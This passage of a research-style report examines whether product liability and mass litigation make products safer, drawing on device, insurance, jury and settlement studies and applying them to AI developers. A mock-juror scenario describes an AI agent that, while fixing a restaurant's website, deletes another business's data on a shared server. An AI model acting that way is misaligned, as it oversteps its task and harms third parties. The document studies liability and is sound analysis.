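Rubin and Shepherd (2007) looked more broadly at accidental deaths across states as they limited liability, and found fewer deaths after most of the limits. Lower liability costs could save lives by making medicines and safety equipment cheaper, or by making people more careful. But accidental deaths include many falls and drownings that nobody would have sued over, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to the law. Courtemanche and Garuccio, however, cite a study in which caps raised deaths from medical and surgical complications. According to Jotwell, nearly a dozen studies have produced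 mixed results on whether liability makes drivers more careful.

### Research and new products

Liability can also affect safety by changing what companies invent. Viscusi and Moore (1993) studied large American firms in the 1980s and found that those with higher liability insurance premiums spent more on research. This counts against the claim that liability stifles innovation, but it is only a correlation. A company that makes new heart valves will have high premiums and a large research budget because of what it makes, even if neither causes the other.

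Galasso and Luo's 2017 study of medical device patents gives better evidence. It found that companies patented fewer devices when states made it harder to sue doctors. Doctors who worry about lawsuits will presumably pay more for equipment that prevents mistakes, so pressure on a product's users can encourage its makers to improve it.

Lawsuits can also fall on the wrong company. After a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the material. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, compared innovation in implants with other fields before and after suppliers' liability risk jumped. Large suppliers withdrew from the implant market, and innovation in many kinds of permanent implant fell sharply. The suppliers' own patenting of polymers, the plastics used in implants, did not change significantly. A supplier that earns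 very little from implants has no reason to risk huge claims over them. When it leaves the market, patients who need other kinds of implant lose out. The study measures patents, though, and doesn't show how many patients were worse off.

Mass litigation against the manufacturers themselves had milder effects. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. Sixteen of them faced a total of 215,483 cases in 37 MDLs. In a typical year without litigation, a company had a 37% chance of applying to sell a new device in one of the affected categories. During litigation, which lasted about seven years, the chance fell by around 40%, to roughly 22%. Competitors in the same category slowed about half as much.

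The slowdown ended soon after the litigation did, and it didn't spread to other kinds of device. Meanwhile, companies filed more patents related to safety. Devices they introduced during the litigation drew fewer reports of malfunction, injury and death than earlier ones, and a smaller share of the reports were serious. Devices that came out afterwards did better still.

This is the closest evidence on whether mass litigation leads to safer products, and it is encouraging. But Galasso and Luo didn't know how many patients used each device, so half as many reports could mean that a device is twice as safe or that half as many surgeons choose it. To test whether litigation caused what they observed, they also used two regulatory changes that made lawsuits more or less likely. In the 2024 version, these checks support the direction of the main result but provide little evidence of its size,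 because they imply that litigation cuts the chance of a new product by more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible.

The delay in new products may be partly defensive. If a company redesigns a device during a lawsuit, the plaintiffs' lawyers may present the new design as proof that the old one was defective. States differ on whether a jury can hear this argument, and defence lawyers advise companies to think carefully before redesigning anything. People in the industry told Galasso and Luo that companies do worry about this. A lawsuit can therefore give a company reason both to make a safer product and to wait several years before selling it.

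The same study shows how much lawyers depend on regulators for information about injuries. Between 1999 and 2019 the Food and Drug Administration collected 5.8 million reports of problems with devices in a database that it kept from the public. Reports in the public database predicted lawsuits, but additional reports in the hidden one didn't.

### Why the results diverge, and what carries over to AI

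Doctors bear the cost of lawsuits only indirectly. About 31% of American doctors have faced a malpractice suit, but more than 70% of those suits ended without a payment, and insurers usually cover the rest. Many patients injured by negligence never sue, while some who received good care do, so being careful may do little to protect a doctor from lawsuits. Ordering an extra test costs the doctor nothing and looks good to a jury.

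A large AI developer is more like a hospital chain than a doctor. It has its own lawyers, it can study all the complaints against it together, and it can change every copy of its product at once. Sage and Underhill argue that liability works better on organisations, because most serious medical errors come from how an organisation runs rather than from one person's carelessness. The many null results for doctors are therefore weak evidence that lawsuits won't affect developers. The evidence on defensive practice probably applies to developers, though their defensive measures would differ. A doctor can order an unnecessary scan at the health insurer's expense, but a developer loses customers if its chatbot refuses too many questions, so it will be more willing to add disclaimers, which cost it almost nothing.

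The aircraft study is most relevant to users who can take precautions. A law firm might check an AI-drafted contract less carefully if it expects the developer to pay for mistakes. But a 14-year-old who confides in a chatbot is unlikely to take less care because his parents could sue, and a delusional man can't take the care that a pilot can. Moral hazard is therefore a reasonable objection to making developers liable for business errors, but a poor one in the cases that specialists have brought so far.

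Rich developers are unlikely to abandon chatbots, since they earn too much from them, but they could well abandon some customers, as the polymer suppliers did. Suppose a developer earns $50,000 a year by supplying its model to a small mental health app. Liability for a single death could cost it far more, so it may refuse to supply such apps. The app might then switch to a free model from a company with weaker safeguards and few assets, much as some pilots turned to homebuilt planes. Courts could reduce this risk by making the app's owner pay for its own mistakes, just as the limits on joint and several liability seem to have helped in childbirth.

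AI developers are unlikely to repeat the device makers' long slowdown, because a developer that cut its new releases by 40% for seven years would probably fall far behind its competitors. Developers release new models so often that one more change may not look like an admission of fault. But they might hold back a specific safeguard while a lawsuit over its absence is pending, especially if the safeguard would be easy to describe to a jury.

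Developers also keep logs of how people use their products, which device makers mostly can't do. A developer could count how many conversations in a million encourage a delusion before and after it changes a model, which would solve the problem Galasso and Luo had with usage. But the developer controls the logs, so to see them outsiders would need its cooperation, a court order or a regulator.

None of these studies isolates the effect of a specialised plaintiffs' bar. The device study comes closest, since specialists dominate mass litigation, but it compares products that faced mass litigation with products that didn't. It can't show what would have happened if ordinary lawyers had brought the same suits without shared documents, experts and money. A better test might use a law that makes sharing easier, such as the one Virginia adopted in 1989, but companies sell the same cars and drugs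 in Virginia as elsewhere, so comparing states might not reveal an effect on safety.

Such comparisons are even harder for AI, because there are only a few large developers and each usually releases the same model across the country, so no state can serve as a comparison for the others. Researchers could instead compare different risks within one model. If developers became much better at handling suicidal users after families sued over suicides, but no better at handling an equally serious danger that had not led to lawsuits, litigation would be a likely cause of the improvement. Publicity could also explain it, because the lawsuits and the news coverage tend to concern the same deaths.

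## Surveys, interviews and jury experiments

Medical device companies filed more safety patents while they faced mass litigation, but a patent doesn't record who asked for the redesign or why. Researchers have tried to find out by asking people in organisations that face lawsuits. Their answers explain fairly well how a lawsuit can lead to a decision. They are weaker evidence of how often it does, because respondents may not know why their organisation changed something, and many have a stake in the findings.

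### What manufacturers said

George Eads and Peter Reuter interviewed product safety officials at nine large manufacturers for RAND's *Designing Safer Products* (1983). They concluded that liability was the most fundamental outside pressure on design, ahead of customers and regulators. But the lesson companies drew from liability was roughly "be careful, or you will be sued." The National Academy of Engineering's *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) cites the study for the point that engineers don't learn from liability "how to be safe or how safe to be."

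A regulator can require a fuel tank to survive a crash at 30 miles an hour. A jury that awards a burned driver $3 million doesn't have to say whether it objected to the tank, the warning label or the company's chief witness. Other companies learn even less from a confidential settlement. A developer that pays a bereaved family to settle learns that suicidal users are a legal risk, but not whether a filter, a time limit or an age check would have satisfied a jury.

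The interviews support the study's conclusion less strongly than its summary implies. Officials also talked about regulation and reputation, and liability seems to have made designs significantly safer at only one of the nine companies.

The Conference Board, a business research group, used larger samples. In 1987 it surveyed risk managers at 232 major corporations. Because of product liability, 32% had made a product's design safer, 37% had improved labels and 22% had changed how they manufactured or operated. The risk managers reported hardly any effect on revenue or market share. Many in business disliked that finding, and in 1988 the Conference Board surveyed chief executives instead. Of these, 35% said that their experience of liability had led them to make products safer and 47% to improve warnings, but 36% had dropped product lines and 30% had decided against introducing new products.

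Jones and Hunziker (1994), in *Overview and Perspectives*, note that the two surveys reached opposite conclusions. On safety, though, the figures are close. The surveys differ mainly on the costs, and the respondents had different interests. A risk manager wants to show that risk management works, while a chief executive who wants weaker liability laws has a reason to stress the damage. Only about 270 of the 2,000 chief executives replied, or 14%, so companies with a grievance may be overrepresented. (Jones and Hunziker describe it as a survey of 500 executives, so even the sample size is uncertain.)

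The consulting firm Egon Zehnder got a much better response when it telephoned 101 senior executives in 1987. Over half said their companies had added safety features because of the threat of liability, and a fifth said their companies had given up a product. Two-thirds thought liability mainly made companies more careful rather than less innovative.

These surveys cannot show whether the abandoned products were worth having. Monsanto, a chemical company, decided not to sell a new insulation material that could have replaced asbestos, and blamed the excesses of product liability. The Environmental Protection Agency had identified the material as a possible carcinogen. Green's *Tort Law, Deterrence and Innovation* calls the evidence from RAND and the Conference Board "sketchy" and notes that nobody has systematic data on the dangerous products that liability kept off the market.

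Engineers described costs that a survey of executives could miss. Jones and Hunziker report that car engineers felt constrained even in discussing safety improvements, for the same reason that device makers worried about redesigning a product during a lawsuit. An engineer in the light aircraft industry said that staff sometimes spent 20% of their time on documents for lawsuits. Other contributors to the same volume considered liability an expensive nuisance that didn't seriously restrict innovation. In *Product Liability and the Economics of Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices*, Garber (1993) likewise found that the effects vary by industry. He adds that they depend on what decision makers believe about the chance and consequences of a suit. A few famous cases could therefore influence AI developers more than the real odds justify.

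The risk manager of a Californian supermarket chain gave perhaps the clearest account of how lawsuits change decisions. When he proposed a costly safety measure in the early 1990s, his superiors often thought the gain in customer goodwill was too uncertain to justify it. But they usually approved it if he could show that it would have prevented a recent claim. The chain also charged claims to the store where the accident happened, which reduced the store manager's bonus. A recent lawsuit could similarly help an AI company's safety team get a later release date that it had already asked for.

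### Doctors and defensive medicine

In May 2003, David Studdert and colleagues surveyed Pennsylvania doctors in six specialties that attract many lawsuits, including neurosurgery and obstetrics. Malpractice insurance was expensive and hard to rely on at the time. According to Newswise's *Defensive medicine widespread among physicians in specialties at high risk of lawsuits*, 824 doctors replied, 65% of those surveyed, and 93% of them said they practised defensive medicine.

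Among those who described their latest defensive act, 43% had used a scan that the patient didn't clinically need. 42% had restricted their practice in the previous three years, for example by giving up trauma surgery or avoiding patients who seemed likely to sue. Pew Charitable Trusts, which funded the study, drew attention to this loss of care in *Two JAMA Studies Indicate Malpractice System May Hurt Americans' Access* (2005).

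The 93% figure does not show how much defensive medicine doctors practise, because a doctor who orders one unnecessary scan a year counts the same as one who orders ten a day. It is therefore compatible with the military hospital study, which put the extra spending at about 5%. Doctors who worried about their insurance or felt burdened by premiums reported more defensive medicine. They may have practised more of it, or anger may have affected their answers. Doctors who earn a fee for each scan may also prefer to blame lawyers for unnecessary ones.

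Defensive medicine is also common outside the United States. *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices*, a 2026 survey of emergency doctors in Turkey, cites an estimate that about three-quarters of doctors worldwide practise some form of it. Many of them work in countries where patients sue much less often than Americans do, so their answers probably reflect their fear of being sued more closely than their actual risk.

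Narrower questions can be more informative. A Harvard team asked New York doctors to rate, from 1 to 5, how much various factors influenced their standard of care. The threat of a malpractice suit averaged 2.54, below continuing education at 3.73 and above outside peer review at 1.78. In Canada, Gerald Robertson surveyed surgeons two years after a court had broadened their duty to explain risks to patients. Only 26% had heard of the ruling, but almost 60% of those had changed their practice.

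### Hospitals that learn from claims

An organisation can also learn about its own mistakes from a lawsuit. For *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (2013), the law professor Joanna Schwartz surveyed more than 400 hospital staff who handled risk, claims or quality and interviewed 35 people in depth. She found that hospitals were becoming more open about errors, although critics had argued that malpractice suits make hospitals hide them, and that most hospitals used lawsuits in their work on patient safety.

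A malpractice claim may reveal an error that no nurse or doctor reported. Discovery then produces a detailed account, with testimony and expert opinions that an internal review might lack. After several years, a hospital can look for patterns across its claims, such as repeated delays in one maternity ward. Claims arrive late and cover only the patients who sue, so they are useful only alongside other records.

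Most of Schwartz's respondents had the job of learning from claims, so they had reason to say that it works, and she didn't measure whether patients became safer. But her earlier research makes the hospital findings more credible, because it found that most police departments made little use of the information in suits against them. An organisation learns little from lawsuits unless somebody has the job of studying them. At General Motors, some lawyers knew about the ignition switch cases, but most executives didn't.

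An AI developer already has the chat logs, so a complaint may add little about what the model wrote. But the logs don't record what happens after the user closes the app. The developer may learn only from a lawsuit that the user stopped eating, attacked someone or died.

### When insurers set the rules

Liability insurance can turn the vague threat of a lawsuit into a specific financial incentive to take precautions. For example, an insurer might expect claims of $1 million a year against a mental health app with no filter for users in crisis and $400,000 with one, and charge the company $1.2 million or $500,000 a year accordingly. If the filter costs $300,000 a year, installing it saves the company $400,000 a year overall, even if nobody has ever sued.

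The insurer could also make cover conditional on the company keeping the filter on. It could leave the company to pay the first $100,000 of each claim, so that carelessness still costs it money. Or it could exclude injuries to children, so that the company would have to block children or bear that risk alone.

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can regulate better than governments in some fields. An insurer sees claims against many companies and loses money if it misjudges them.

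Anaesthesia is one of the best examples. In the 1980s the company that insured Harvard's teaching hospitals raised concerns about malpractice claims, and the hospitals' anaesthetists drew up standards for monitoring patients during surgery. The Harvard doctors put up little resistance, partly because they hoped for lower premiums. The standards took effect in 1985, and accidents fell sharply. The American Society of Anesthesiologists issued national guidelines the next year, and many insurers later cut anaesthetists' premiums.

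Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), doubt that insurers often regulate their customers this effectively. Research into prevention is expensive, and competing insurers can copy the results. An insurer that imposes strict conditions may lose customers to one that doesn't. Insurers can usually protect themselves more cheaply by raising the premium, limiting the payout or excluding the risk. Harvard's insurer avoided much of this problem because the institutions it covered owned it and so kept the benefit of whatever it learned.

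The doubts look stronger for AI than for anaesthesia. Insurers have few past claims to use in calculating premiums, and a developer may replace its model before more claims accumulate. Many losses could also occur at once, which is rare with house fires, because a faulty update to one model could cause harm through ten thousand businesses that use it.

Some insurers have responded with exclusions. In January 2026, optional exclusions for generative AI became available for American general liability policies, drafted by Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the industry. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and wrongs such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley were asking regulators for permission to offer their own AI exclusions, though AIG said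 it had no plans to use them.

Under this kind of exclusion, a company gets no discount for a better filter. A rich developer has to pay claims itself, so it still has a reason to be careful. A small company without insurance may be unable to pay a judgment, so exclusions could weaken enforcement most against the companies that liability already deters least.

Other insurers have started to sell AI cover. Since 2025 the start-up Armilla has offered policies, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that cover losses caused by a customer's AI performing badly. Armilla assesses the AI before insuring it. This is closer to what Ben-Shahar and Logue have in mind, but the policies mostly cover businesses that use AI, not the developers of the largest models.

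### How mock jurors divide the blame

Insurers and developers both have to guess what juries will do, and so far they have few AI verdicts to go on. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each participant judged two of four invented cases:

- **Fake kidnapping.** A fan used AI and other software to clone an influencer's voice, and a scammer used one of his recordings to trick her husband into paying a ransom.
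- **Weight-loss plan.** A man with kidney disease followed an AI diet that a friend had passed on to him. He also fasted on the friend's advice and ignored the AI's warning to see a doctor.
- **Leaked manuscript.** An editor uploaded an author's unpublished novel to an AI, which later reproduced parts of it for strangers, and the author lost a $100,000 book deal.
- **Data loss.** An AI agent that was supposed to fix a restaurant's website deleted another business's data from a shared server.

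Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the developer and the AI system. About 36% gave the system some fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that a machine can't be legally at fault and asked everyone to divide the fault again. In 71 of the 97 verdicts (73%) in which the system had received some fault, the victim, the user or both received a larger share the second time.

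Two participants in the manuscript case initially assigned 10% of the fault to the author, 40% to the developer, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI. One then moved the AI's whole share to the developer, raising the developer's share to 55%. The other settled on 25% for the author, 30% for the developer and 45% for the editor. If each defendant pays only its own share, the developer owes $55,000 under the first verdict and $30,000 under the second. The author can recover a total of $90,000 under the first and $75,000 under the second, provided the editor can pay.

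Some of the shift is arithmetic, because removing one party and scaling up the others' shares raises the victim's percentage. After allowing for this, Nguyen and colleagues still found extra blame moving to the victim or user in 26 of 95 verdicts (27%). This lower figure is the better measure of jurors' attitudes, but the victim loses money whether the shift comes from arithmetic or attitudes.

In a case like that of Ruiz, the invented chatbot user, the user and the victim are the same person, so any blame jurors assign to either reduces the award. None of the four cases tested this. Jurors might be gentler with a deluded man, or with a teenager who has died, than they were with the dieter, who received 64% of the fault on average. The researchers wrote the dieter's case so that the diet itself did no harm, which makes it a poor guide to how far a warning would protect a developer whose product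 caused harm.

The experiment also tested rules under which a small change in fault can greatly change who pays and how much. In some states, a victim who is 50% at fault gets nothing. If Ruiz's losses are $1 million, he would receive $510,000 if he were 49% at fault and nothing at 50%. In a few states, he would get nothing if he were 1% at fault. Under joint and several liability, a developer that is 1% at fault may have to pay the share of a user who has no money. Some states apply that rule only to a defendant with more than half the fault.

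Participants learned either one of these rules or only rules without such thresholds, and watched a calculator convert their percentages into dollars. Few took advantage of this information. Under the threshold rules, 10 of 258 verdicts crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. The four rules together made a result favourable to the victim about 4 percentage points more likely, with a margin of error from almost zero to 8 points, but no single rule had a clear effect.

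Participants who did cross a threshold rarely mentioned the money. One cut the victim's share from 50% to 49% and gave the same reasons as before. Another raised the developer's share from 10% to 51% after assuming that the developer had promised to keep manuscripts safe, a promise that wasn't in the case description.

Real jurors may behave differently. All the participants had at least a bachelor's degree and had passed a reading test. They read one paragraph per case, alone, without lawyers, grieving parents or a manager's damning emails. Under the rule that denies compensation to a victim with any fault, fewer than a quarter of the verdicts started in the range where the researchers expected jurors to be tempted. Best and Donohue (2012) found that, in actual verdicts, juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50% of the fault in states where doing so would leave the victim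 with nothing. States differ in other ways, so the rule may not explain the difference in verdicts.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for developers and users who were careless with generative AI. This would help a victim when jurors shift blame to a user who can't pay. It would not have helped in 23 of the 97 verdicts, where only the victim's share of the blame had grown.

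## How mass lawsuits end: evidence from court records

Very few cases in mass lawsuits reach a jury, although lawyers on both sides spend a lot of time predicting what juries would do. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Statistical Analysis of Multidistrict Litigation Under 28 U.S.C. § 1407* (2025) reports that 1,309,868 cases went into federal multidistrict litigation (MDL) between 1968 and September 2025, and that 17,678 of them (1.3%) went back to other courts for trial. In the last twelve months of that period, MDL judges closed 163,817 cases and 57 went back. This fits the complaint that specialised litigation mostly produces settlements, but the figures don't show how many of the other cases settled, who received the money, or whether any company changed a product.

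### Trials, settlements and dismissals

Trials are rare in ordinary litigation too. In the country's 75 largest counties in 1992, more than 70% of injury cases settled and fewer than 3% ended in a verdict. The panel's count also leaves out bellwether trials that the coordinating judge holds himself. CPR's *MDL Cases Soar* describes the MDL over 3M's military earplugs as the largest in history, with more than 300,000 cases. 3M lost ten of the sixteen jury trials and in 2023 agreed to pay about $6 billion. Those trials helped set the price of all the other claims, so juries can strongly influence settlements even when very few cases are tried.

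Settlements are harder to count than trials. In *Settlement as Construct*, Alexander, Dahlberg and Tucker accept that most civil cases settle but find it difficult to say exactly how many. Court records may show only that a plaintiff dropped the case, which could mean that the company paid the plaintiff or that the evidence was too weak.

Insurance Business' *MDL wave poised to reshape 2026 casualty landscape* reports that 48 MDLs closed over two years and 22 of them ended in settlement. Others ended with nothing for the plaintiffs. In the MDL over whether taking the painkiller acetaminophen during pregnancy causes autism in children, the judge rejected the plaintiffs' experts on causation, and 664 of the 722 cases had closed by September 2025. People who blame a chatbot for a delusion could also lose if a judge rejects their experts on causation.

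Settlement is more common in the MDLs that most resemble the AI cases. In *Repeat Players in Multidistrict Litigation*, Burch and Williams (2017) studied all 73 MDLs over product liability or sales practices that were open in May 2013. By July 2016, 52 had produced at least one settlement.

By the dates Burch and Williams list, the median time from coordination to the first settlement was about three years in the thirty MDLs that settled without a class action (leaving out asbestos, where settlements began before the MDL did). The fastest took ten months and the slowest more than nine years. A first settlement may cover only some of the plaintiffs, and some MDLs never get that far. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation combined the federal cases over Johnson & Johnson's talcum powder in 2016, and 67,580 of the 69,342 cases were still open in January 2026, according to its *MDL Statistics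 Report* (2026).

### Who receives the money

Asbestos litigation has the best-documented costs. *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives* (Carroll, Hensler and colleagues, 2005), a study by the research group RAND, estimates that by the end of 2002 about 730,000 people had filed claims, and companies and insurers had spent $70 billion. Of each dollar, 42 cents reached the claimants, 31 cents paid for the defence, and 27 cents went to the claimants' own lawyers and other costs. The claimants therefore received about $30 billion, an average of roughly $41,000 each, though many were still waiting for some of their money.

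The average hides large differences between claimants. Around 90% of new claims came from people without cancer, and some evidence suggests that most of these people could still live normally. RAND's full report calls individualised justice in asbestos cases "a myth". It found only 526 jury trials with verdicts between 1993 and 2001, covering 1,570 people's claims. Lawyers settled most of the rest under standing agreements. Some agreements paid the same amount for every case, and others sorted cases into a grid by type of illness and a few other facts.

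As the main asbestos manufacturers went bankrupt, lawyers looked for other companies to sue. By 2002 they had named at least 8,400 defendants, including textile and food companies whose workers had breathed in asbestos without ever handling it. RAND points out that this weakens deterrence, because executives who think liability has little to do with their behaviour have no reason to change it. The same could happen with AI. If a chatbot start-up goes bankrupt, its victims' lawyers will have a reason to sue the company that supplied the model, whether or not that company was careless.

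The worst example in Burch and Williams's study is the litigation over Propulsid, a heartburn drug that patients blamed for deaths and heart problems. The maker, Johnson & Johnson, agreed in 2004 to pay patients whose claims a panel of doctors approved. Of 4,245 plaintiffs, 32 qualified, and they shared about $3.7 million. The lead lawyers received $22.5 million, and $40 million went back to the company. In a second settlement the doctors approved 5 of 1,767 claims. Everyone who submitted a claim gave up the right to sue, even if the doctors rejected it. The low approval rate may mean that most of the claims were weak, but then it is hard to see what work justified paying the lawyers about six times what their clients received.

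### What lead lawyers bargain for

Judges appoint a small committee of lawyers to run the plaintiffs' side of an MDL, and tend to choose people who have done it before. In Burch and Williams's data, two lawyers held 21 leadership posts each. The study obtained the terms of thirteen settlements from ten MDLs that did not end in class actions. Each of those ten MDLs had at least one of the five best-connected lawyers among its leaders. The lawyers who negotiated the Propulsid deals predicted that the deals would become a template, and the later settlements copied many of their terms.

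All thirteen settlements contained terms that helped the company end the litigation. Usually the company could cancel the deal unless a large share of plaintiffs accepted, often 90% or more. Many agreements also required the plaintiffs' lawyers to recommend the deal to every client, or at least to use their "best efforts" to get clients to join. A few required lawyers to stop representing anyone who refused.

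Suppose Ruiz, the invented chatbot user, is one of 1,000 plaintiffs, and the developer offers $120 million if at least 95% accept. His lawyer has 40 clients and charges a one-third fee, so she would earn $1.6 million if her clients received the average payment of $120,000. Ruiz wants to hold out until the developer installs a filter for delusional conversations. Under the strictest terms, his lawyer would have to advise him to accept and then drop him if he refused. If 51 people refused, the developer could cancel the deal for everyone. Burch and Williams didn't study conduct terms, such as the filter, but the closing terms they found would make it very hard for a few determined clients to win one.

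Nearly all the settlements also increased the lead lawyers' fees for work that benefits every plaintiff. The settlement over Guidant's heart defibrillators added $29.7 million. Burch and Williams worry that a company could offer lead lawyers generous fees in return for a cheaper deal. They found no proof of this, and they say too few settlements are public to tell whether clients did better or worse with these lawyers.

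Bradt and Rave (2019), in *It's Good to Have the "Haves" on Your Side*, defend the repeat players, the lawyers who lead one mass lawsuit after another, because plaintiffs need someone who can match a company's money and experienced lawyers. Critics call these lead lawyers a cartel, but Bradt and Rave argue that more competition among them could leave plaintiffs worse off. Plaintiffs are buying legal services, but they are also selling the company peace, meaning an end to the litigation. If 1,000 claims are worth $100,000 each, or $100 million in total, a company might pay $130 million to settle all of them at once, because its investors want the uncertainty to end. It wouldn't pay the extra $30 million to a group of quarrelling lawyers who could deliver only half the plaintiffs.

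Bradt and Rave also answer Galanter's point that a plaintiffs' lawyer can't sacrifice one client's case to get a better rule for the next hundred. In an MDL, the lead lawyers control the strategy for every case, so they have some freedom to make such trade-offs. Bradt and Rave admit that this freedom also makes it easier to betray a client.

Clients are often unhappy. In a survey of more than 200 plaintiffs in cases over products aimed at women, 64% were dissatisfied with their lawyers and half didn't feel they could trust them, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Plaintiffs in Mass Tort Cases Not Happy With Their Lawyers*. A plaintiffs' lawyer argues in Lawsuit Information Center's *Survey Finding Flaws in MDL System Misses the Mark* that the respondents don't represent most MDL plaintiffs. He has an interest in saying so, but angry clients are probably more likely to answer a survey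 about their lawyers. *Plaintiffs and Attorneys in Multidistrict Litigation* (Engstrom, Venook and colleagues, 2023) suggests publishing what clients recover and what their lawyers charge, which would settle some of this argument.

There seems to be a strong case that repeat players win plaintiffs more money, but a weaker one that they make products safer. A united group of plaintiffs that can extract an extra $30 million could demand a safer product instead, but its lead lawyers would earn nothing from that because they work on contingency.

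### Firms that settle in bulk

Some law firms, which the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom calls settlement mills, advertise heavily, take on large numbers of small claims, mostly from car accidents, and rarely file a lawsuit. Most claims settle within two to eight months of the accident, according to a summary of her research by McConnell (2010). McConnell, a defence lawyer, sees some similarities between settlement mills and mass litigation.

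These firms are useful to many of their clients. In *Run-of-the-Mill Justice*, Engstrom (2009) finds that people with minor injuries or doubtful claims get quick and fairly generous payments, while seriously injured people with good claims are the least likely to benefit. Hershovitz (2013) compares the arrangement to a no-fault insurance scheme in *Late-Night Law Firms* and sees little wrong with it for minor accidents, provided clients know what they are getting.

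However, a settlement mill does almost nothing for safety, because a firm that never files suit gets no discovery. If a developer offered $5,000 to anyone with a plausible complaint about its chatbot, such firms could sign up thousands of people and everyone involved might be satisfied, but nobody outside the company would see the developer's tests. Ruiz, who has permanent kidney damage, would be among the clients better served by another firm.

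### The silica diagnoses

High volume also attracts claims that should never have been filed. In the early 2000s, more than 10,000 people sued over silicosis, a lung disease that workers get from breathing silica dust. Janis Graham Jack, the federal judge in Texas who oversaw their cases, had the plaintiffs fill in forms naming the doctors who had diagnosed them. Twelve doctors had diagnosed more than 9,000 of them, and thousands of the plaintiffs had already filed claims for asbestos disease.

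A three-day hearing in February 2005 showed that many of the silicosis claims rested on "faulty or nearly nonexistent medical diagnoses" (Inman, 2005, *Judge's Order Shows Contempt for Doctors' and Lawyers' Tactics*). Judge Jack concluded that all but one of the claims depended on unreliable diagnoses, which "were manufactured for money" (Behrens and Schaecher, 2010, *RAND Institute for Civil Justice Report on the Abuse of Medical Diagnostic*). Some of the plaintiffs may have had silicosis, but nobody could tell which ones.

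Weak claims waste money and weaken deterrence. Suppose one developer's chatbot injures 200 users and a more careful competitor's injures 20. Advertising brings in 800 weak claims against each company, and both settle every claim for $10,000. The careless developer pays $10 million and the careful one pays $8.2 million, so causing 90% fewer injuries lowers the cost by only 18%.

The silica case also shows that a judge can catch bad claims by asking simple questions early, although it still took twenty months. Since December 2025, Rule 16.1 has encouraged judges to ask sooner. The U.S. Supreme Court (2025) adopted it as the first federal rule written for MDLs. Under the rule, the judge "should" hold an early conference. Before the conference, the two sides normally report on how and when they will exchange the facts behind their claims and defences, and give their views on how to choose, pay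 and review the lead lawyers.

Jones Day, a large firm that defends companies, expects early challenges to weak claims under Rule 16.1, the new federal rule for multidistrict litigation (*New Federal Rule Will Help Discourage Meritless Claims in Multidistrict Litigation*, 2025). Crowell & Moring's *FRCP 16.1 Now in Play for MDLs* (2025) notes that many people doubt the rule will change much, because it doesn't oblige judges to do anything. The rule also doesn't govern state courts, so it doesn't apply to the California proceeding against OpenAI.

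### Investors in lawsuits

Many plaintiffs' firms now rely on third-party funding, which can affect when they settle. Suppose a firm borrows $10 million at 20% a year. After three years it owes $17.3 million, and the developer offers the firm's clients $100 million. The firm would collect a 40% fee of $40 million and keep $22.7 million after repaying the loan. If it fights for another three years and wins $130 million, its fee is $52 million but the debt has grown to $29.9 million, so it keeps $22.1 million. The clients would get $18 million more by waiting, while the firm would get slightly less. Without the loan, though, the firm might have had to accept a much worse offer in the first year.

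Like the lawyers, investors have no financial reason to want conduct terms. They may also pay for the advertising that brings in weak claims. Judges often don't know that an investor is involved. The federal court in New Jersey requires lawyers to disclose outside funding, but Rule 16.1 doesn't mention such funding.

### Three kinds of ending

Settlements differ in how much they reveal and in what they require. Many end in a confidential payment, so outsiders may not learn how much the company paid. Of the 31 MDLs in Burch and Williams's study that settled without a class action or bankruptcy, 21 did so on terms that outsiders could not read.

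When a payment is public, as with 3M's $6 billion earplug settlement, other companies can at least see what a similar case might cost them. The settlement couldn't make the earplugs safer, because 3M had stopped selling them in 2015. In mass litigation, the product has often left the market by the time the lawyers agree on a sum.

The opioid settlements are the best recent example of conduct terms with monitoring. By 2019 the federal proceeding included more than 1,600 suits by cities, counties, states and others (Burch, 2019, *Does Multidistrict Litigation Deny Plaintiffs Due Process?*). In agreements that became final in 2022, the three largest American drug distributors agreed to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years, and Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay up to $5 billion. State and local governments must spend most of the money on treating and preventing addiction.

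The distributors also agreed to changes in how they work that no single injured patient could have negotiated. Previously each distributor could see only its own shipments, so a pharmacy that one had cut off could order from another. The settlement set up an independent clearinghouse to combine their data. The distributors have to look for suspicious orders and refuse to fill them, their sales staff can't take part in those decisions, and an independent monitor checks that they comply.

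The plaintiffs' identity explains much of the difference. Governments pay for ambulances, foster care and prisons year after year, so they gain from preventing future addiction in a way that a patient with a past injury doesn't. The tobacco agreement, which also contained conduct terms, was likewise a deal with states. The judge in the opioid MDL, Dan Polster, also helped by telling the lawyers early on that he wanted fewer pills in circulation. Not every judge would do this, and Stanford Law School's *Facilitating and Structuring Settlements* describes some who think arranging settlements isn't their job.

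The governments might have achieved less at trial. In November 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it thought the state had stretched public nuisance law too far. The companies settled partly because they also risked losing in court, so the governments got safeguards that a court might never have ordered.

Still, the terms came late. Opioid prescribing had fallen by almost half between 2012 and 2020, and by 2022 illegally made fentanyl was causing most overdose deaths. Johnson & Johnson promised to stop selling opioids in the United States, but it had already decided to do so. Conduct terms are easiest to win when the company gives up little by agreeing to them, so assessing them means checking what the company was doing before it signed.

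### When a settlement deters

In the economic model, a money-only settlement can still deter a company that expects to pay again for new injuries and to pay less if there are fewer of them. If most claims are weak, a flat fee per claim doesn't ensure that fewer injuries will mean lower payments. A deal that also covers future injuries removes the expectation of paying again. In the 1990s asbestos companies tried to settle with people who hadn't yet sued, and the Supreme Court rejected two such agreements. Those workers had already breathed the dust, so greater care could no longer have protected them. But a similar agreement for a chatbot still on sale would remove much of the developer's reason to make it safer.

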